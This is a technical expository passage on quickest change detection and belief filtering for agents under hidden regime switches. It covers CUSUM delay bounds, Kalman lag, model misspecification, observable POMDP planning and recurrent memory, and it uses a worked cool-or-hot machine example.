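Without a probability distribution for the change time, the probability of a false alarm has no clear meaning. Lorden instead measured false alarms by the mean number of steps *γ* before a detector raises an alarm when no change ever happens. He measured delay by the worst case over all possible change times and signals before the change. Pollak's later criterion also uses the worst change time, but averages over the earlier signals that raised no alarm.

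How quickly the belief filter responds depends on the earlier signals. After a long run of dark steps, the belief is at its floor of 0.0033 and takes about 19 steps to reach 0.2, instead of 14.

For large *γ*, the smallest possible worst-case delay is approximately

ln *γ* / *D*,

where *D* is the information rate after the change. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, explains the formula as a budget: the detector has to collect ln *γ* nats before stopping, and each step supplies *D* of them on average. The logarithm comes from how rarely a cool machine imitates a hot one. The probability that it ever produces *h* nats of misleading evidence, counting from a given step, is at most *e*^−*h*. For CUSUM, the mean time to a false alarm is at least *e^h*, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) notes, so a threshold of ln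 *γ* is enough.

Lorden proved the bound for signals that are independent within each regime, and showed that CUSUM attains it as *γ* grows. Moustakides later proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal under Lorden's criterion. Pollak's criterion has been harder, and earlier results left open the smallest delay possible under it at a finite false-alarm level. *Pollak's Minimax Quickest Change Detection* (2026) addresses this question.

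Lai extended the bound to signals that depend on earlier ones, which matters for most real sensors. *Modeling and Quickest Detection of a Rapidly Approaching Object* (2023) describes his version, in which the evidence from each signal is the log-ratio of its probabilities given all earlier signals, and *D* is the long-run average of this evidence.

Knowing how often changes happen adds little to the rate of climb. In the Bayesian bound of *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015), it adds −ln(1 − *ρ*) to the information rate, where *ρ* is the probability of a change at each step. For the machine, that is 0.002 nats, less than 1% of the information from the light.

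### The numbers for the machine

For one false alarm per 1,000 cool steps, the formula gives a delay of 6.91 / 0.223, or about 31 steps. About a quarter of hot spells end sooner than that. For one false alarm per 10,000 cool steps, the delay is about 41 steps, and a third of hot spells end before then. Each tenfold reduction in false alarms adds about ten steps to the delay.

These figures are only the leading term of a limit, and the omitted terms are large at these modest values of *γ*. A counter that adds 2 for a warning and subtracts 1 for a dark step, never going below zero, behaves almost exactly like CUSUM, because the evidence from a warning is nearly twice that from a dark step. Solving a small set of linear equations gives the counter's average times, which provide a nearly exact check on the figures.

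| CUSUM threshold | Guaranteed mean time to a false alarm | Calculated mean time | Calculated average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln 100 = 4.6 | 100 | about 1,050 | about 20 |
| ln 1,000 = 6.9 | 1,000 | about 10,000 | about 30 |

A designer who wants at most one false alarm per 1,000 steps and sets the threshold at ln 1,000 will detect a change about as late as the formula predicts, but false alarms will be ten times rarer than required. Tuning the threshold by simulation instead reduces the delay to about 20 steps. The formula correctly predicts how the delay grows as false alarms become rarer, but here it overestimates the minimum delay by about ten steps.

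Weak signals are a bigger problem than the choice of threshold. If the light came on with probability 0.35 in a hot machine, the formula would give a delay of 113 steps for one false alarm per 1,000. That is longer than the average hot spell, and two thirds of hot spells would be over by then.

### Detectors that use only part of the evidence

The bound assumes that both signal distributions are known. A real detector usually uses a score that is higher after a change but isn't the exact log-likelihood ratio. Itkin extends the formula to this case by replacing *D* with a realised information rate. Let *Y* be the amount the detector adds at each step, with a negative average before the change and a positive one after it. Let *ω* be the positive number for which the average of *e*^(*ωY*) before the change is 1. The realised rate is *ω* times the average of *Y* after the change. It can't exceed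 *D*, and it equals *D* when *Y* is the log-likelihood ratio. The simple counter above has a realised rate of 0.2228, almost the same as the 0.2231 for the exact ratio.

Itkin's own application shows a much larger loss. The task is to detect when a language model starts to hallucinate, or make claims its source text does not support. The detector reads 33 features of each token (a word or piece of a word). Itkin estimates that these features carry 3.5 nats per token, which gives a minimum delay of about 1.3 tokens at one false alarm per 100.

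A trained recurrent network caught fewer than a third of the unsupported passages, and took 11 to 13 tokens to detect those. Counting the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens, while the average unsupported passage lasts only about 11. According to Itkin, the delay exceeds the theoretical minimum of 1.3 tokens mainly because the network's score captures less than a quarter of the information in the features. A further factor of about two remains because the score is strongly correlated from one token to the next and the detector raises its alarm too soon for the limit formula to be accurate. The 1.3-token minimum is doubtful because it assumes the features are independent and normally distributed. Itkin attributes the 41-token delay of a plain CUSUM to the same assumption.

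### How late the detector can be on a bad day

With the threshold at ln 1,000, the machine's delay averages about 30 steps, but the standard deviation is about 17, so some hot spells go unnoticed for much longer. The mean time to a false alarm is of limited use to someone who needs a whole shift without one. With a fixed threshold, a false alarm becomes almost certain if the machine stays cool for long enough.

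Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *High Probability Latency Quickest Change Detection over a Finite Horizon*, limit both the probability of any false alarm during the run and the probability of a delay longer than *d*. Their detector is CUSUM with a threshold that rises with the logarithm of the elapsed time, which keeps the total probability of a false alarm below the chosen limit however long the run lasts. The rising threshold also makes *d* grow with the logarithm of the length of the run, and they prove that no detector can avoid growth of this order.

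For a run of 1,000 steps in the machine example, with both probabilities limited to 5%, Huang and Veeravalli's upper bound guarantees detection within about 180 steps. By then, five in six hot spells have ended. The leading terms of their lower bound give only 22 steps. In their simulations, where the mean of a Gaussian signal rose by one standard deviation, the actual figure was closer to the upper bound. They call the lower bound very loose and suspect this is mainly because it also applies to detectors that know the run's length in advance.

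### Changes to an unknown regime

So far the agent has known what a hot machine looks like. If it knows only the general form of the change, it can use a CUSUM that picks, from a specified family of regimes, the one that best fits the signals since the supposed change. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work, explains that this method still attains the bound to first order. However, the extra search can add to the delay at realistic false-alarm rates.

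*Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning via Online High-Confidence Change-Point Detection* (Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva, 2021) describes a reinforcement learning agent with such a detector. The agent starts with no list of regimes. For each regime it finds, it trains a separate policy and neural networks that predict the next state and reward. It runs one CUSUM statistic for each known regime, comparing that regime's predictions with those of the current one. Another statistic compares the current model with an imaginary one whose prediction misses the actual result by a fixed number of standard deviations. If the current model keeps predicting worse than the imaginary one, the agent treats the regime as new and starts a new model.

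They tested it on a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, which had to cope with headwinds, faulty joints and new target speeds. After training, when the regime changed every 25 steps, the agent earned nearly as much reward as an oracle that had the best policy for every regime and detected each change immediately. The threshold was 100 nats, which corresponds to a nominal false-alarm rate of about one in 10^43 steps.

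The machine's agent could not use a threshold of 100 nats, since it would need about 450 steps to reach it at 0.223 nats per step, which is longer than four average hot spells. The robot can use one because a broken joint affects many precisely measured quantities at once, so a few steps supply 100 nats. The result is good evidence that CUSUM works inside a learning agent when changes are conspicuous, but it is little guide to how well CUSUM detects faint signals of danger.

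The false-alarm guarantee also assumes that the agent's models are correct, but the agent learns them from limited data. Alegre and colleagues reduce this problem by turning the detector off for a warm-up period in each new regime. They acknowledge that some such period is unavoidable, because no method can work if regimes change arbitrarily fast. The agent also never distinguished the headwind from normal conditions, since the wind barely changed how the robot moved. This was harmless because one policy suited both conditions, but it would do harm if a regime changed the damage while hardly affecting anything the agent could observe.

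### Learning when to raise the alarm

Even a suitable statistic needs a threshold. The asymptotic formulas can be quite inaccurate, as in the machine example, and exact solutions exist only for simple models such as Shiryaev's. In *Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Stopping in POMDPs*, Cooper and Meyn (2025) instead let an agent learn the stopping rule in simulation.

One approach models detection as a POMDP with two actions, continue and stop. The penalty is the delay plus a constant *κ* times the number of steps by which an alarm comes too early. An alarm just before the change therefore adds only a small penalty, whereas the usual criterion counts all false alarms equally. The agent sees only the CUSUM statistic and does not compute the full belief. It decides whether to stop using Q-learning, which estimates the long-run penalty of each action from experience.

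In the main test, the mean of a Gaussian signal rose by half a standard deviation. The learned rule's cost was within 3% of the cost of CUSUM with the best possible threshold, even when the statistic used the wrong signal distribution. This result is reassuring but modest, because with a single statistic the agent nearly always learned a threshold rule, which could at best match the best threshold.

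Learning helped more when the designer's assumptions were wrong. In one variant, the change came at a high rate in three quarters of the runs and at a low rate in the rest. The learned rule beat Shiryaev's test, which uses a single constant rate. In another variant, the agent observed two CUSUM statistics, each computed with a different incorrect signal distribution. For *κ* of 3 or more, the agent's cost was lower than that of either statistic with its own best threshold, because the agent could learn which combinations of the two values justified an alarm.

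Some of the progress since Cooper and Meyn's *Reinforcement Learning Design for Quickest Change Detection* (2024) has been in making the learning more reliable. The newer paper proves that its algorithm converges under stated conditions, and gives an example that diverges when one of them fails. But training still requires a simulator that generates realistic changes and records when each one happened. Cooper and Meyn acknowledge that in the applications they care about, such as faults in power lines, nobody fully knows how the signals will behave after the change.

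### Lag behind a steady rise

When the temperature keeps rising, the question is how far the estimate falls behind it, because a drift may have no moment of change to detect.

Suppose the temperature rises by a steady amount *r* per step, on top of its usual random movement. Let *e* be the average amount by which the Kalman filter's estimate is too low. At the next step the temperature rises by *r*, so the gap becomes *e* + *r*. The filter then closes a fraction *K* of the gap, which leaves (1 − *K*)(*e* + *r*). The lag stops growing when this equals *e*, so

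*e* = *r*(1 − *K*) / *K*.

With the gain of 0.095 found earlier, the estimate is about 9.5 steps behind. If the temperature rises by 0.05 degrees per step, the estimate is 0.48 degrees too low on average, about 1.5 times the filter's calculated error of 0.31. More readings do not reduce the lag because it has already reached its steady state.

This lag can badly mislead an agent near a safety limit. When the estimate is half a degree below the limit during the steady rise, the filter calculates about a 5% probability that the machine is already unsafe, but the true probability is nearly 50%.

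A designer can reduce the lag by increasing the size of the random movements assumed in the filter. The table compares an assumed value of 0.1 per step, which matches the temperature's actual random movement, with an assumed value of 0.3. The last two columns show the root-mean-square error, which combines lag and random error.

| Assumed drift | Gain | Lag during the rise | Stated error | Actual error, no steady rise | Actual error during the rise |
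|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.57 |
| 0.3 | 0.258 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

The larger assumption cuts the lag to 0.14 but raises the stated error to 0.51, because the filter follows the noise in each reading more closely. The larger assumption is better if steady rises are common or especially dangerous, but not if the temperature mostly wanders.

Another option is to keep the slow filter and test for a rise separately. Once the lag has built up, each reading exceeds the filter's prediction by 0.53 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.05. This gives an information rate of 0.125 nats per step, so by the formula a CUSUM on these differences needs about 55 steps to detect the rise at one false alarm per 1,000 steps. By then the temperature has risen by nearly three degrees. A filter can also treat the rate of rise as a second hidden variable, which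 removes the lasting lag but makes the estimate noisier when the temperature is level.

### Signals that arrive late

All these inference delays arise because each signal is weak, even when it reaches the agent immediately. A slow network or slow processing causes a sensor delay, in which the information may be clear but out of date. More evidence per step shortens only the inference delay.

Any delay in the signal adds to the delay in the estimate. If the machine's light reached the agent 20 steps late, every alarm would come 20 steps later. The agent could still correct for the age of its information by applying the prediction step 20 times without a new signal. This would turn a belief of 0.90 that the machine was hot 20 steps ago into a belief of 0.74 that it is hot now.

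For a robot with many moving parts, the agent has to learn the prediction step, and small errors compound when it applies the step repeatedly. *Directly Forecasting Belief for Reinforcement Learning with Delays* (2025) bounds the total error. If each prediction adds an error of up to *ε* and multiplies any existing error by up to *L*, the error after Δ steps may be as large as *ε*(*L*^Δ − 1)/(*L* − 1). With *L* = 1.05, that is about 10*ε* after 8 steps and about 10,000*ε* after 128.

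The paper's method avoids the repetition by predicting all the missing states at once. It uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, whose inputs are the last state that arrived and the actions and rewards since then. The transformer learns from recordings made without delays. The paper reports tests on three simulated robots, with scores scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 1 is a standard agent with no delay.

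| Robot | Delay in steps | Direct forecasting | Best competing method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 8 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Half-Cheetah | 128 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Hopper | 8 | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| Hopper | 128 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Walker2d | 8 | 0.99 | 1.07 |
| Walker2d | 128 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

With a delay of 8 steps, the best competing methods did somewhat better than direct forecasting. They give the policy the old state and the list of actions taken since, without predicting the present state, and this is manageable while the list is short. At 128 steps, direct forecasting was far ahead on all three robots but still recovered less than half of the performance lost to the delay. The agents in these tests eventually received the complete state, so they had no hidden regime to infer from weak signals.

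## How wrong the estimate stays, and what a wrong model does to it

An agent's estimate lags behind every switch, so even an agent with the correct model and immediate signals is wrong on some steps. A step counts as an error if the regime the agent considers more probable is not the actual one. The error floor is the smallest possible long-run share of steps that are errors.

### The error floor

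The floor is roughly the rate at which the regime switches times the number of steps the agent is wrong after each switch. The machine heats up once every 600 steps on average and cools down equally often. Just before it heats up, the belief is typically about 0.009, or −4.7 in log-odds. The log-odds must rise to zero before "hot" becomes the more probable regime, which takes about 21 steps at 0.223 nats per step. Just before the machine cools, the belief is about 0.96, and the log-odds take 16 or 17 steps to fall to zero at 0.193 nats per step. The agent is therefore wrong on about 38 steps in every 600, or 6%.

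This estimate leaves out false alarms and hot spells that end before the agent notices them. A more careful calculation, which replaces the light with a continuous signal of about the same strength, gives 5.6%. For comparison, an agent that always answers "cool" is wrong on 16.7% of steps.

The same reasoning gives a general formula. Suppose that two regimes each switch with a small probability *ε* per step. During a long spell, the belief in the other regime falls to roughly *ε*, so the agent needs about ln(1/*ε*) nats to change its mind after a switch. If each step supplies *D* nats, the share of wrong steps is about

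*ε* ln(1/*ε*) / *D*.

*Asymptotic filtering for finite state Markov chains* (Khasminskii and Zeitouni, 1996) derives the exact limit of the error as switches become rare. *Stability of the Nonlinear Filter for Slowly Switching Markov Chains* (Chigansky, 2006) restates this result for two regimes with equal switching rates and a sensor that is equally reliable in both. In that case, the result agrees with the heuristic, including the constant. *On Filtering for a Hidden Markov Chain under Square Performance Criterion* (Golubev, 2000) derives the corresponding limit for the mean-square error.

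Because of the logarithm, the error falls more slowly than the switching rate. If both of the machine's switching probabilities were ten times smaller, the error would fall only sixfold, from about 6% to 1%, because the agent would be more confident before each switch and would take 10 to 12 steps longer to detect it. At the original switching rate, a second, independent light would double the information rate and reduce the error to about 3.5%.

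The formula fails when the signals are so weak that a spell usually ends before the agent recognises it. *On filtering of Markov chains in strong noise* (Chigansky, 2005) studies this case, where the belief stays close to the long-run share of each regime. In the machine example, the agent's belief would always stay near 1/6, so it would be wrong whenever the machine was hot.

Part of the error comes from having to answer immediately. *Entropy Rate for Hidden Markov Chains with rare transitions* (Peres and Quas, 2010) shows that the error is only of order *ε*, without the logarithm, if the estimator can also use later signals. Its method takes a block of signals that probably contains at most one switch and picks the switching time that makes the signals most probable. The chance of misplacing the switch by *k* steps falls exponentially with *k*, so the average number of wrong steps per switch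 stays bounded however rare switches become. For the machine, this average is about seven, which gives an error of roughly 2.4%.

### Forgetting a wrong starting belief

A filter is stable if the effect of a wrong starting belief fades over time. We can measure this by comparing two agents that receive the same signals and use the same correct model but start from different beliefs. If the filter is stable, their beliefs converge.

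For two regimes that switch slowly, Chigansky's theorem gives the speed. The difference between the two beliefs shrinks at a long-run rate equal to the information rate in each regime, weighted by the share of time spent there. For the machine this is

5/6 × 0.193 + 1/6 × 0.223 = 0.198 per step,

so the difference shrinks by a factor of *e* about every 5 steps and by a factor of about 140 over 25 steps. The theorem describes the limit of ever slower switching, but at the machine's actual rates the figure is only slightly different.

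The information rate affects this speed through the prediction step. Each signal adds the same amount to both agents' log-odds, so it leaves the gap between them unchanged. Prediction narrows the gap by adding the same 0.002 chance of heating to both beliefs. In a long cool spell, this addition offsets the average loss of 0.193 in log-odds per step. If it increases a small belief by a fifth, then a sixth of the new belief is the same for both agents, whatever they believed before. More informative signals push the belief lower, so prediction replaces a larger share of it.

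Stability shrinks the filter's difference from the exact belief, but it does not shorten the delay after a switch, because the exact belief also lags. Two agents that start with beliefs of 1/2 and 1/6 will agree almost perfectly after 50 cool steps, at a belief near 0.009. If the machine then turns hot, both need about 14 steps to reach 0.2.

Chigansky shows that a starting belief can be forgotten faster in a slower environment. When regimes switch very often, the present regime depends little on earlier ones, so any starting belief quickly becomes irrelevant. When they switch rarely, the signals hold the belief near 0 or 1, where each prediction step removes much of the log-odds gap between beliefs that started differently. Forgetting can be slowest in between, because the belief has to move from one end to the other after each switch, and prediction hardly narrows the gap along the way.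 Making switches rarer reduces the time spent moving and so can speed up forgetting. But if the regime never switched, prediction would do nothing and the gap would never close.

Chigansky notes that the Kalman filter behaves differently. When the machine's temperature drifts by 0.1 per step, the error from a wrong starting estimate shrinks by a factor of *e* every 10 steps. If the drift were half as large, the same reduction would take 20 steps, because the filter would give each new reading less weight.

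With more than two regimes, Chigansky's theorem guarantees only a minimum speed. For each regime, the theorem uses the information rate against the regime hardest to distinguish from it, so two nearly identical regimes can make the guarantee very weak.

### Planning from recent history

If a filter forgets its starting point, an agent could discard old signals and recompute its belief from a recent window. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time*, prove that this works under a condition on the signals alone. A POMDP is *γ*-observable if, whenever two beliefs differ by some amount, the signal probabilities they predict differ by at least *γ* times that amount. (Both differences are sums of absolute differences.)

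For the machine, *γ* is 0.3. An agent with a belief of 0.1 in "hot" expects the light with probability 0.23, and an agent with a belief of 0.6 expects it with probability 0.38. A difference of 0.5 in belief therefore becomes a difference of 0.15 in the predicted probability of the light. The condition must hold for every pair of beliefs, which is a stronger requirement than being able to distinguish every pair of regimes. Suppose the machine also had a warm regime in which the light showed with probability 0.35. An agent certain of "warm" and an agent that gave "cool" and "hot" probability 0.5 each would predict the same signals, so *γ* would be zero. In general, *γ* can be positive only if there are at least as many possible signals as hidden states.

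The belief contraction theorem shows that a belief computed from a uniform starting guess converges to the true belief exponentially fast, on average over the signals. In its simplified form, which leaves out a constant, the expected difference after *t* steps is at most (1 − *γ*⁴)^*t* *S*, where *S* is the number of hidden states. The theorem holds for every policy, however the hidden state changes. This is useful because a designer can often add a sensor but can seldom change how a machine heats up.

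Golowich and colleagues prove two versions of this result. The simpler proof uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two beliefs. The prediction step can't increase this divergence, and the correction step lowers it, on average over signals, by exactly the divergence between the two predicted signal distributions. Suppose the correct belief in "hot" is 0.1 and the other agent's belief is 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0.368. A warning would raise it to 0.530 and a dark step would lower it to 0.276, for a probability-weighted average of 0.334. A single signal can therefore move the two beliefs further apart, even though signals bring them closer on average.

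This argument alone gives only slow forgetting, because the average drop in divergence can become very small compared with the divergence that remains. Golowich and colleagues therefore track the square root of the divergence. They show that if the average divergence hardly falls, the divergence must vary a lot from signal to signal, which lowers the average of the square root. This proof requires a window that grows with the square of the logarithm of the accuracy. To prove the exponential rate in the theorem above, they apply the same main ideas to the 2-Rényi divergence, which lets them control rare large jumps in the difference.

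The theorem's constants are far too loose for a designer to use in choosing the window length. To bring the expected difference for the machine below 0.01, the simplified formula gives a window of about 650 steps. The simpler of the two full proofs gives about 7 million steps with its constants included, while Chigansky's rate suggests that about 27 are enough. The theorem is useful for showing that the required window grows only logarithmically with the accuracy and the number of states.

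Golowich and colleagues turn this into a planning method that treats each possible recent history as a state and computes the best action for it. The computing time is quasipolynomial, so it grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than an exponential. They also show that, under a standard assumption about the difficulty of logical problems, no polynomial-time method exists. The cool-or-hot machine doesn't need the method, because its belief is a single number, whereas a window of 27 light signals has 134 million possible values. The method is meant for problems with so many hidden states that listing the possible beliefs would take even more computation.

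*Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) shows that fast forgetting is sufficient for efficient planning but not necessary. A POMDP is *ρ*-decodable if some rule can guess the hidden state correctly from one signal with probability at least *ρ*, whatever the state is. Over enough steps, at least one guess is almost certainly right. If the agent knew which one, it could compute its exact belief from that step onwards. It doesn't know, so it keeps a probability for each possible time since the last correct guess. This gives a compact approximation of the belief even when the belief depends on signals from long ago.

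Decodability is a weaker condition than observability, and the best *ρ* is easy to compute, whereas computing the best *γ* is NP-hard in the worst case. For the machine, the best *ρ* is 0.62. We can infer little about the light from this, because a coin toss would already give 0.5. With *S* hidden states, random guessing achieves 1/*S*, so the three-regime machine with *γ* = 0 is still at least 1/3-decodable. The result therefore matters for problems with many states where *ρ* does not shrink towards zero. It guarantees that an agent can plan efficiently, but the agent's estimate may still be inaccurate.

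### Wrong switching probabilities

These planning results assume the agent knows the true model. A wrong model adds a new error to the estimate at every step, while the error from a wrong starting belief enters only once and then fades.

A designer is most likely to get the switching probabilities wrong, because a recording of 6,000 steps contains only about ten examples of the machine heating up. Suppose the designer sets the filter's probability of turning hot to 0.0002 per step when the true value is 0.002. In a long cool spell, the filter's belief that the machine is hot settles near 0.0009 instead of 0.009, which is 2.3 nats lower. After the machine turns hot, the belief then takes about 25 steps to reach 0.2 instead of 14, but false alarms become roughly ten times rarer. If the designer instead sets the probability to 0.02, the cool-spell belief is about 0.08, and two warnings within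 three steps are enough to raise it above 0.2. The filter then detects heat in about 5 steps but raises a false alarm about every 20 cool steps, compared with about every 200 for the correct filter.

In both cases the wrong rate has much the same effect as a different alarm threshold. At low beliefs it shifts the log-odds by a constant, so a designer who knew about the mistake could undo most of it by moving the threshold. For the filter that assumes 0.0002, a threshold of about 0.024 would restore nearly the original behaviour. This fits another result of Khasminskii and Zeitouni, who constructed simple filters that reach the error floor in the limit of rare switches without using the switching rates. Knowing the rates to within an order of magnitude is therefore often good enough.

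Assuming that the regime never changes is much worse, because nothing then stops the log-odds from falling. If such a filter begins at even odds and the machine stays cool for 500 steps, its log-odds fall to about −96. When the machine turns hot, the filter takes about 425 steps to reach 0.2, which is longer than four average hot spells. Over the long run, the machine spends five steps cool for every hot one, so the log-odds fall by 0.12 per step on average. The filter's probability that the machine is cool therefore approaches 1, and eventually hot spells of ordinary length barely change it.

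### A wrong observation model

An error in the observation model can reverse the meaning of the evidence. The table shows what happens when the true probability that the light shows is 0.5 in a hot machine and 0.2 in a cool one, but the designer has the wrong value for the hot machine.

| Assumed probability of the light in a hot machine | Average evidence for "hot" per step, hot machine | Average evidence for "hot" per step, cool machine |
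|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | +0.176 | −0.054 |
| 0.5 (correct) | +0.223 | −0.193 |
| 0.8 | 0.000 | −0.832 |
| 0.9 | −0.288 | −1.363 |

Underestimating the sensor's reliability does little harm here. Each step in a hot machine adds less evidence, but the belief also starts higher, so it takes about as long as before to reach 0.2. Overestimating the reliability is dangerous, because a filter that expects the light on 80% of hot steps counts every dark step as strong evidence that the machine is cool. In a hot machine, these dark steps exactly cancel the warnings. If the filter expects 90%, it treats the readings from a hot machine as overall evidence against heat, so waiting longer doesn't help the agent detect it.

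The average evidence for "hot" in a hot machine is positive only if the true signal probabilities are closer, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to those the filter assumes for a hot machine than to those it assumes for a cool one. For the filter with the correct original numbers, the average evidence changes sign when the light shows on 34% of steps. If the sensor aged and the light in a hot machine faded to 35%, the filter would gain only 0.015 nats per step, compared with 0.061 for a filter whose model included the fading. If the light in a *cool* machine rose to 35% instead, the evidence would favour "hot" on average, and the false alarms would never stop for long.

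### Counting the same evidence twice

The machine's filter also assumes that each signal within a regime is independent of the last. Real sensors often violate this assumption because they smooth their readings, respond slowly or react to a disturbance that lasts several steps.

If the light takes a fresh reading only every fifth step and repeats it in between, the filter treats the five copies as five separate pieces of evidence. After a long dark run, when the filter's belief is at its minimum of 0.0033, one mistaken reading produces five warnings in a row and raises the belief to 0.38, well past the point where the agent should turn cautious. A filter that counted the reading once would put the probability at about 0.06. Under cool conditions, one fresh reading in five is a warning, so the filter that counts every copy raises a false alarm about every 25 steps.

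The agent's belief is then far too extreme for its evidence, and raising the alarm threshold only partly compensates. The proper correction is to use the probability of each signal given the earlier ones, as Lai's version of the delay bound does. Once the first copy of a reading has arrived, a repeat is certain in either regime, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and it adds no evidence. A designer who doesn't know how the signals depend on each other can make a crude correction by dividing the evidence by a rough estimate of the number of copies. This removes most of the overconfidence but can't recover the lost information. Five copies of one reading still supply only 0.223 nats in a hot machine, so detection takes much longer than with five independent readings.

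### Bounds on the error of an approximate filter

A designer would like a guarantee that small modelling errors cause only small errors in the belief. The theory is most complete for the Wonham filter, the continuous-time version of the regime filter, in which the signal is a noisy curve whose average slope depends on the regime. Chigansky and Van Handel showed earlier that the error from wrong parameters does not build up over time and vanishes as the parameters approach the true ones, but their bounds were too loose to give useful numbers.

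Cohen and Fausti (2023), in *Exponential contractions and robustness for approximate Wonham filters*, provide bounds that a designer can compute. They use the Hilbert distance between beliefs, which for two regimes is simply the gap in log-odds. When two filters share the correct model but start from different beliefs, this gap shrinks at a rate of at least

*λ* = 2 × the smallest value of √(*q_ij* *q_ji*) over all pairs of regimes,

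where *q_ij* is the rate of switching from regime *i* to regime *j*. For an approximate filter, the starting error fades at this rate, and so does each new error made along the way. The total therefore stays bounded if the new errors do. If they are of constant size, the limit is roughly the error added per unit of time divided by *λ*.

The guarantee requires that every regime can switch directly to every other. If a fault is irreversible, or if the machine can only go from cool to hot by passing through warm, *λ* is zero and the bound is uninformative. Cohen and Fausti acknowledge that this condition is very strong but consider it necessary for an explicit rate. The error bounds also require that both filters start with a positive probability for every regime and that the approximate filter's probabilities never reach zero.

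With the machine's switching rates, *λ* is 0.009 per step, so the guaranteed forgetting takes about 112 steps for each factor of *e*, compared with about 5 by Chigansky's theorem. The guaranteed rate is slower because it holds for every possible sequence of signals and relies only on the switching. For the filter that assumes a heating probability of 0.0002, the new error at its usual low belief is about 2 nats per step, and dividing by 0.009 gives a bound of more than 200 nats on the gap, while the actual gap is 2.3. Cohen and Fausti also give a tighter bound that follows the approximate filter's belief as it changes. In simulations with up to 100 regimes, it was clearly better than the fixed-rate bound but still far from the actual error.

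The analysis also suggests that a designer should accept approximations in the transition model before the sensor model. If the filter processes the signals exactly and is wrong only about the transitions, several error terms disappear and the bound holds on every run instead of only on average. A designer who knows the sensor well but has only a rough idea of the switching rates is in this position. An uncertain sensor is the harder case. In the machine example, a heating probability wrong by a factor of ten delayed the alarm by 11 steps, while expecting the light on 80% of hot steps instead of 50% left the filter with no evidence of heat on average.

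## Learning the estimate when no model is given

The filters described so far need switching probabilities and an observation model, or data to fit them. An agent without these can still learn to use past signals. The designer can give it a window of recent signals, a memory trained on reward, a model trained to predict, or access to the hidden variable during training only. These options have different training objectives, and the objective largely determines whether the agent learns anything like a belief.

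### A window of recent signals

The simplest choice is to give the policy the last several signals and train it to maximise reward in the usual way. This training does not require the policy to form a belief, but a long enough window contains nearly everything the belief depends on, because a filter's starting point has less effect on its estimate as signals accumulate.

For the cool-or-hot machine, an agent that sees the last four signals does best by being cautious when at least two of them are warnings. It earns about 0.68 per step, compared with 0.6 for an agent that sees only the newest signal. With the last 20 signals and a threshold of seven warnings, it earns about 0.80. However, a 20-signal window has about a million possible contents, so an agent that learns a separate value for each one needs a great deal of experience. A neural network can generalise between similar windows, but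 it still has to learn that the number of warnings matters and their exact order hardly matters.

A window of recent steps doesn't help when the important event happened before the window began. In Corazza and colleagues' gene therapy task, an agent moves around a 5 × 5 grid and cures a patient by visiting three gene sites in a set order, one of them twice, with any detours in between. An agent with a four-step window finished training with an average return of 38.1, compared with 83.6 for their own method and 10.6 for an agent without memory. The window agent's performance was also unstable. In the last 20 of 501 evaluations, 39 of its 50 training runs fell at least once from triggering the cure in at least 90% of episodes to 20% or less.

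In one traffic task, the agent causes lasting congestion if it performs three "hold, then advance" pairs in a row. Remembering the last four steps should be enough to avoid this, because the agent could add an extra hold whenever it sees two such pairs. The trained agent still caused the congestion in 41.3% of its final test episodes, which shows that an agent may not learn to use the information it needs even when its memory contains it.

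### Memory trained only on reward

A recurrent network replaces the window with an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step using the latest action and signal. In recurrent Q-learning, the network estimates the long-run value of each action. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A transformer can instead process the stored history at every step, so its memory is a long window with learned weights.

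This objective doesn't include a belief either. But the correct action values depend on the history only through the belief, and a filter computes each new belief from the old belief, the action and the signal, just as the network computes its new internal state. The belief filter is therefore one solution to the network's training problem, though any other summary of the history that gives the right values is equally good.

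The summary can be much simpler than the exact filter. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a linear memory with a well-chosen adaptation parameter can identify the hidden state almost as well as the optimal decoder. As jumps between states become rare, the linear memory's error vanishes at the same rate as the optimal decoder's.

For the machine, such a memory could multiply its running total of evidence by 0.95 at each step and then add the new evidence. By a rough calculation, its estimate of the regime would be wrong on 6% to 7% of steps, compared with about 5.6% for the exact filter. The linear rule that Veliz-Cuba and colleagues tested did much worse in slow environments, but they had tuned it to match the exact filter's resting points and the speed at which it returns to them. A linear memory does better if it forgets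 more slowly when switches are rarer.

### Testing for a belief inside the network

Testing whether trained networks contain a belief requires environments where the correct belief is known. In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) used Q-learning to train five kinds of recurrent network in two families of such environments.

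In the T-Maze, the agent sees at the start whether a treasure is up or down from the junction at the end of a corridor, and has to remember this until it gets there. In a stochastic version, 30% of its moves go in a random direction. In Mountain Hike, the agent walks over rough terrain towards a summit and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude. A harder version also hides which way the agent is facing. The researchers computed the belief exactly in the T-Maze and approximated it with a particle filter in Mountain Hike.

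They measured the mutual information between the network's internal state and the belief, which is the number of bits that one provides about the other. To estimate it, they trained a second network on pairs of an internal state and a belief, some from the same moment and some matched at random, to score the pairs from the same moment higher. The two kinds of pair are easier to tell apart when the mutual information is higher, and the second network's scores give a lower bound on it.

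The mutual information and the return both rose during training, and networks with more information about the belief usually earned more.

| Environment | Linear correlation with return | Rank correlation with return |
|---|---|---|
| T-Maze, corridor of 50 | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| T-Maze, corridor of 100 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Stochastic T-Maze, corridor of 50 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mountain Hike | 0.59 | 0.30 |
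| Mountain Hike, unknown direction | 0.60 | 0.62 |

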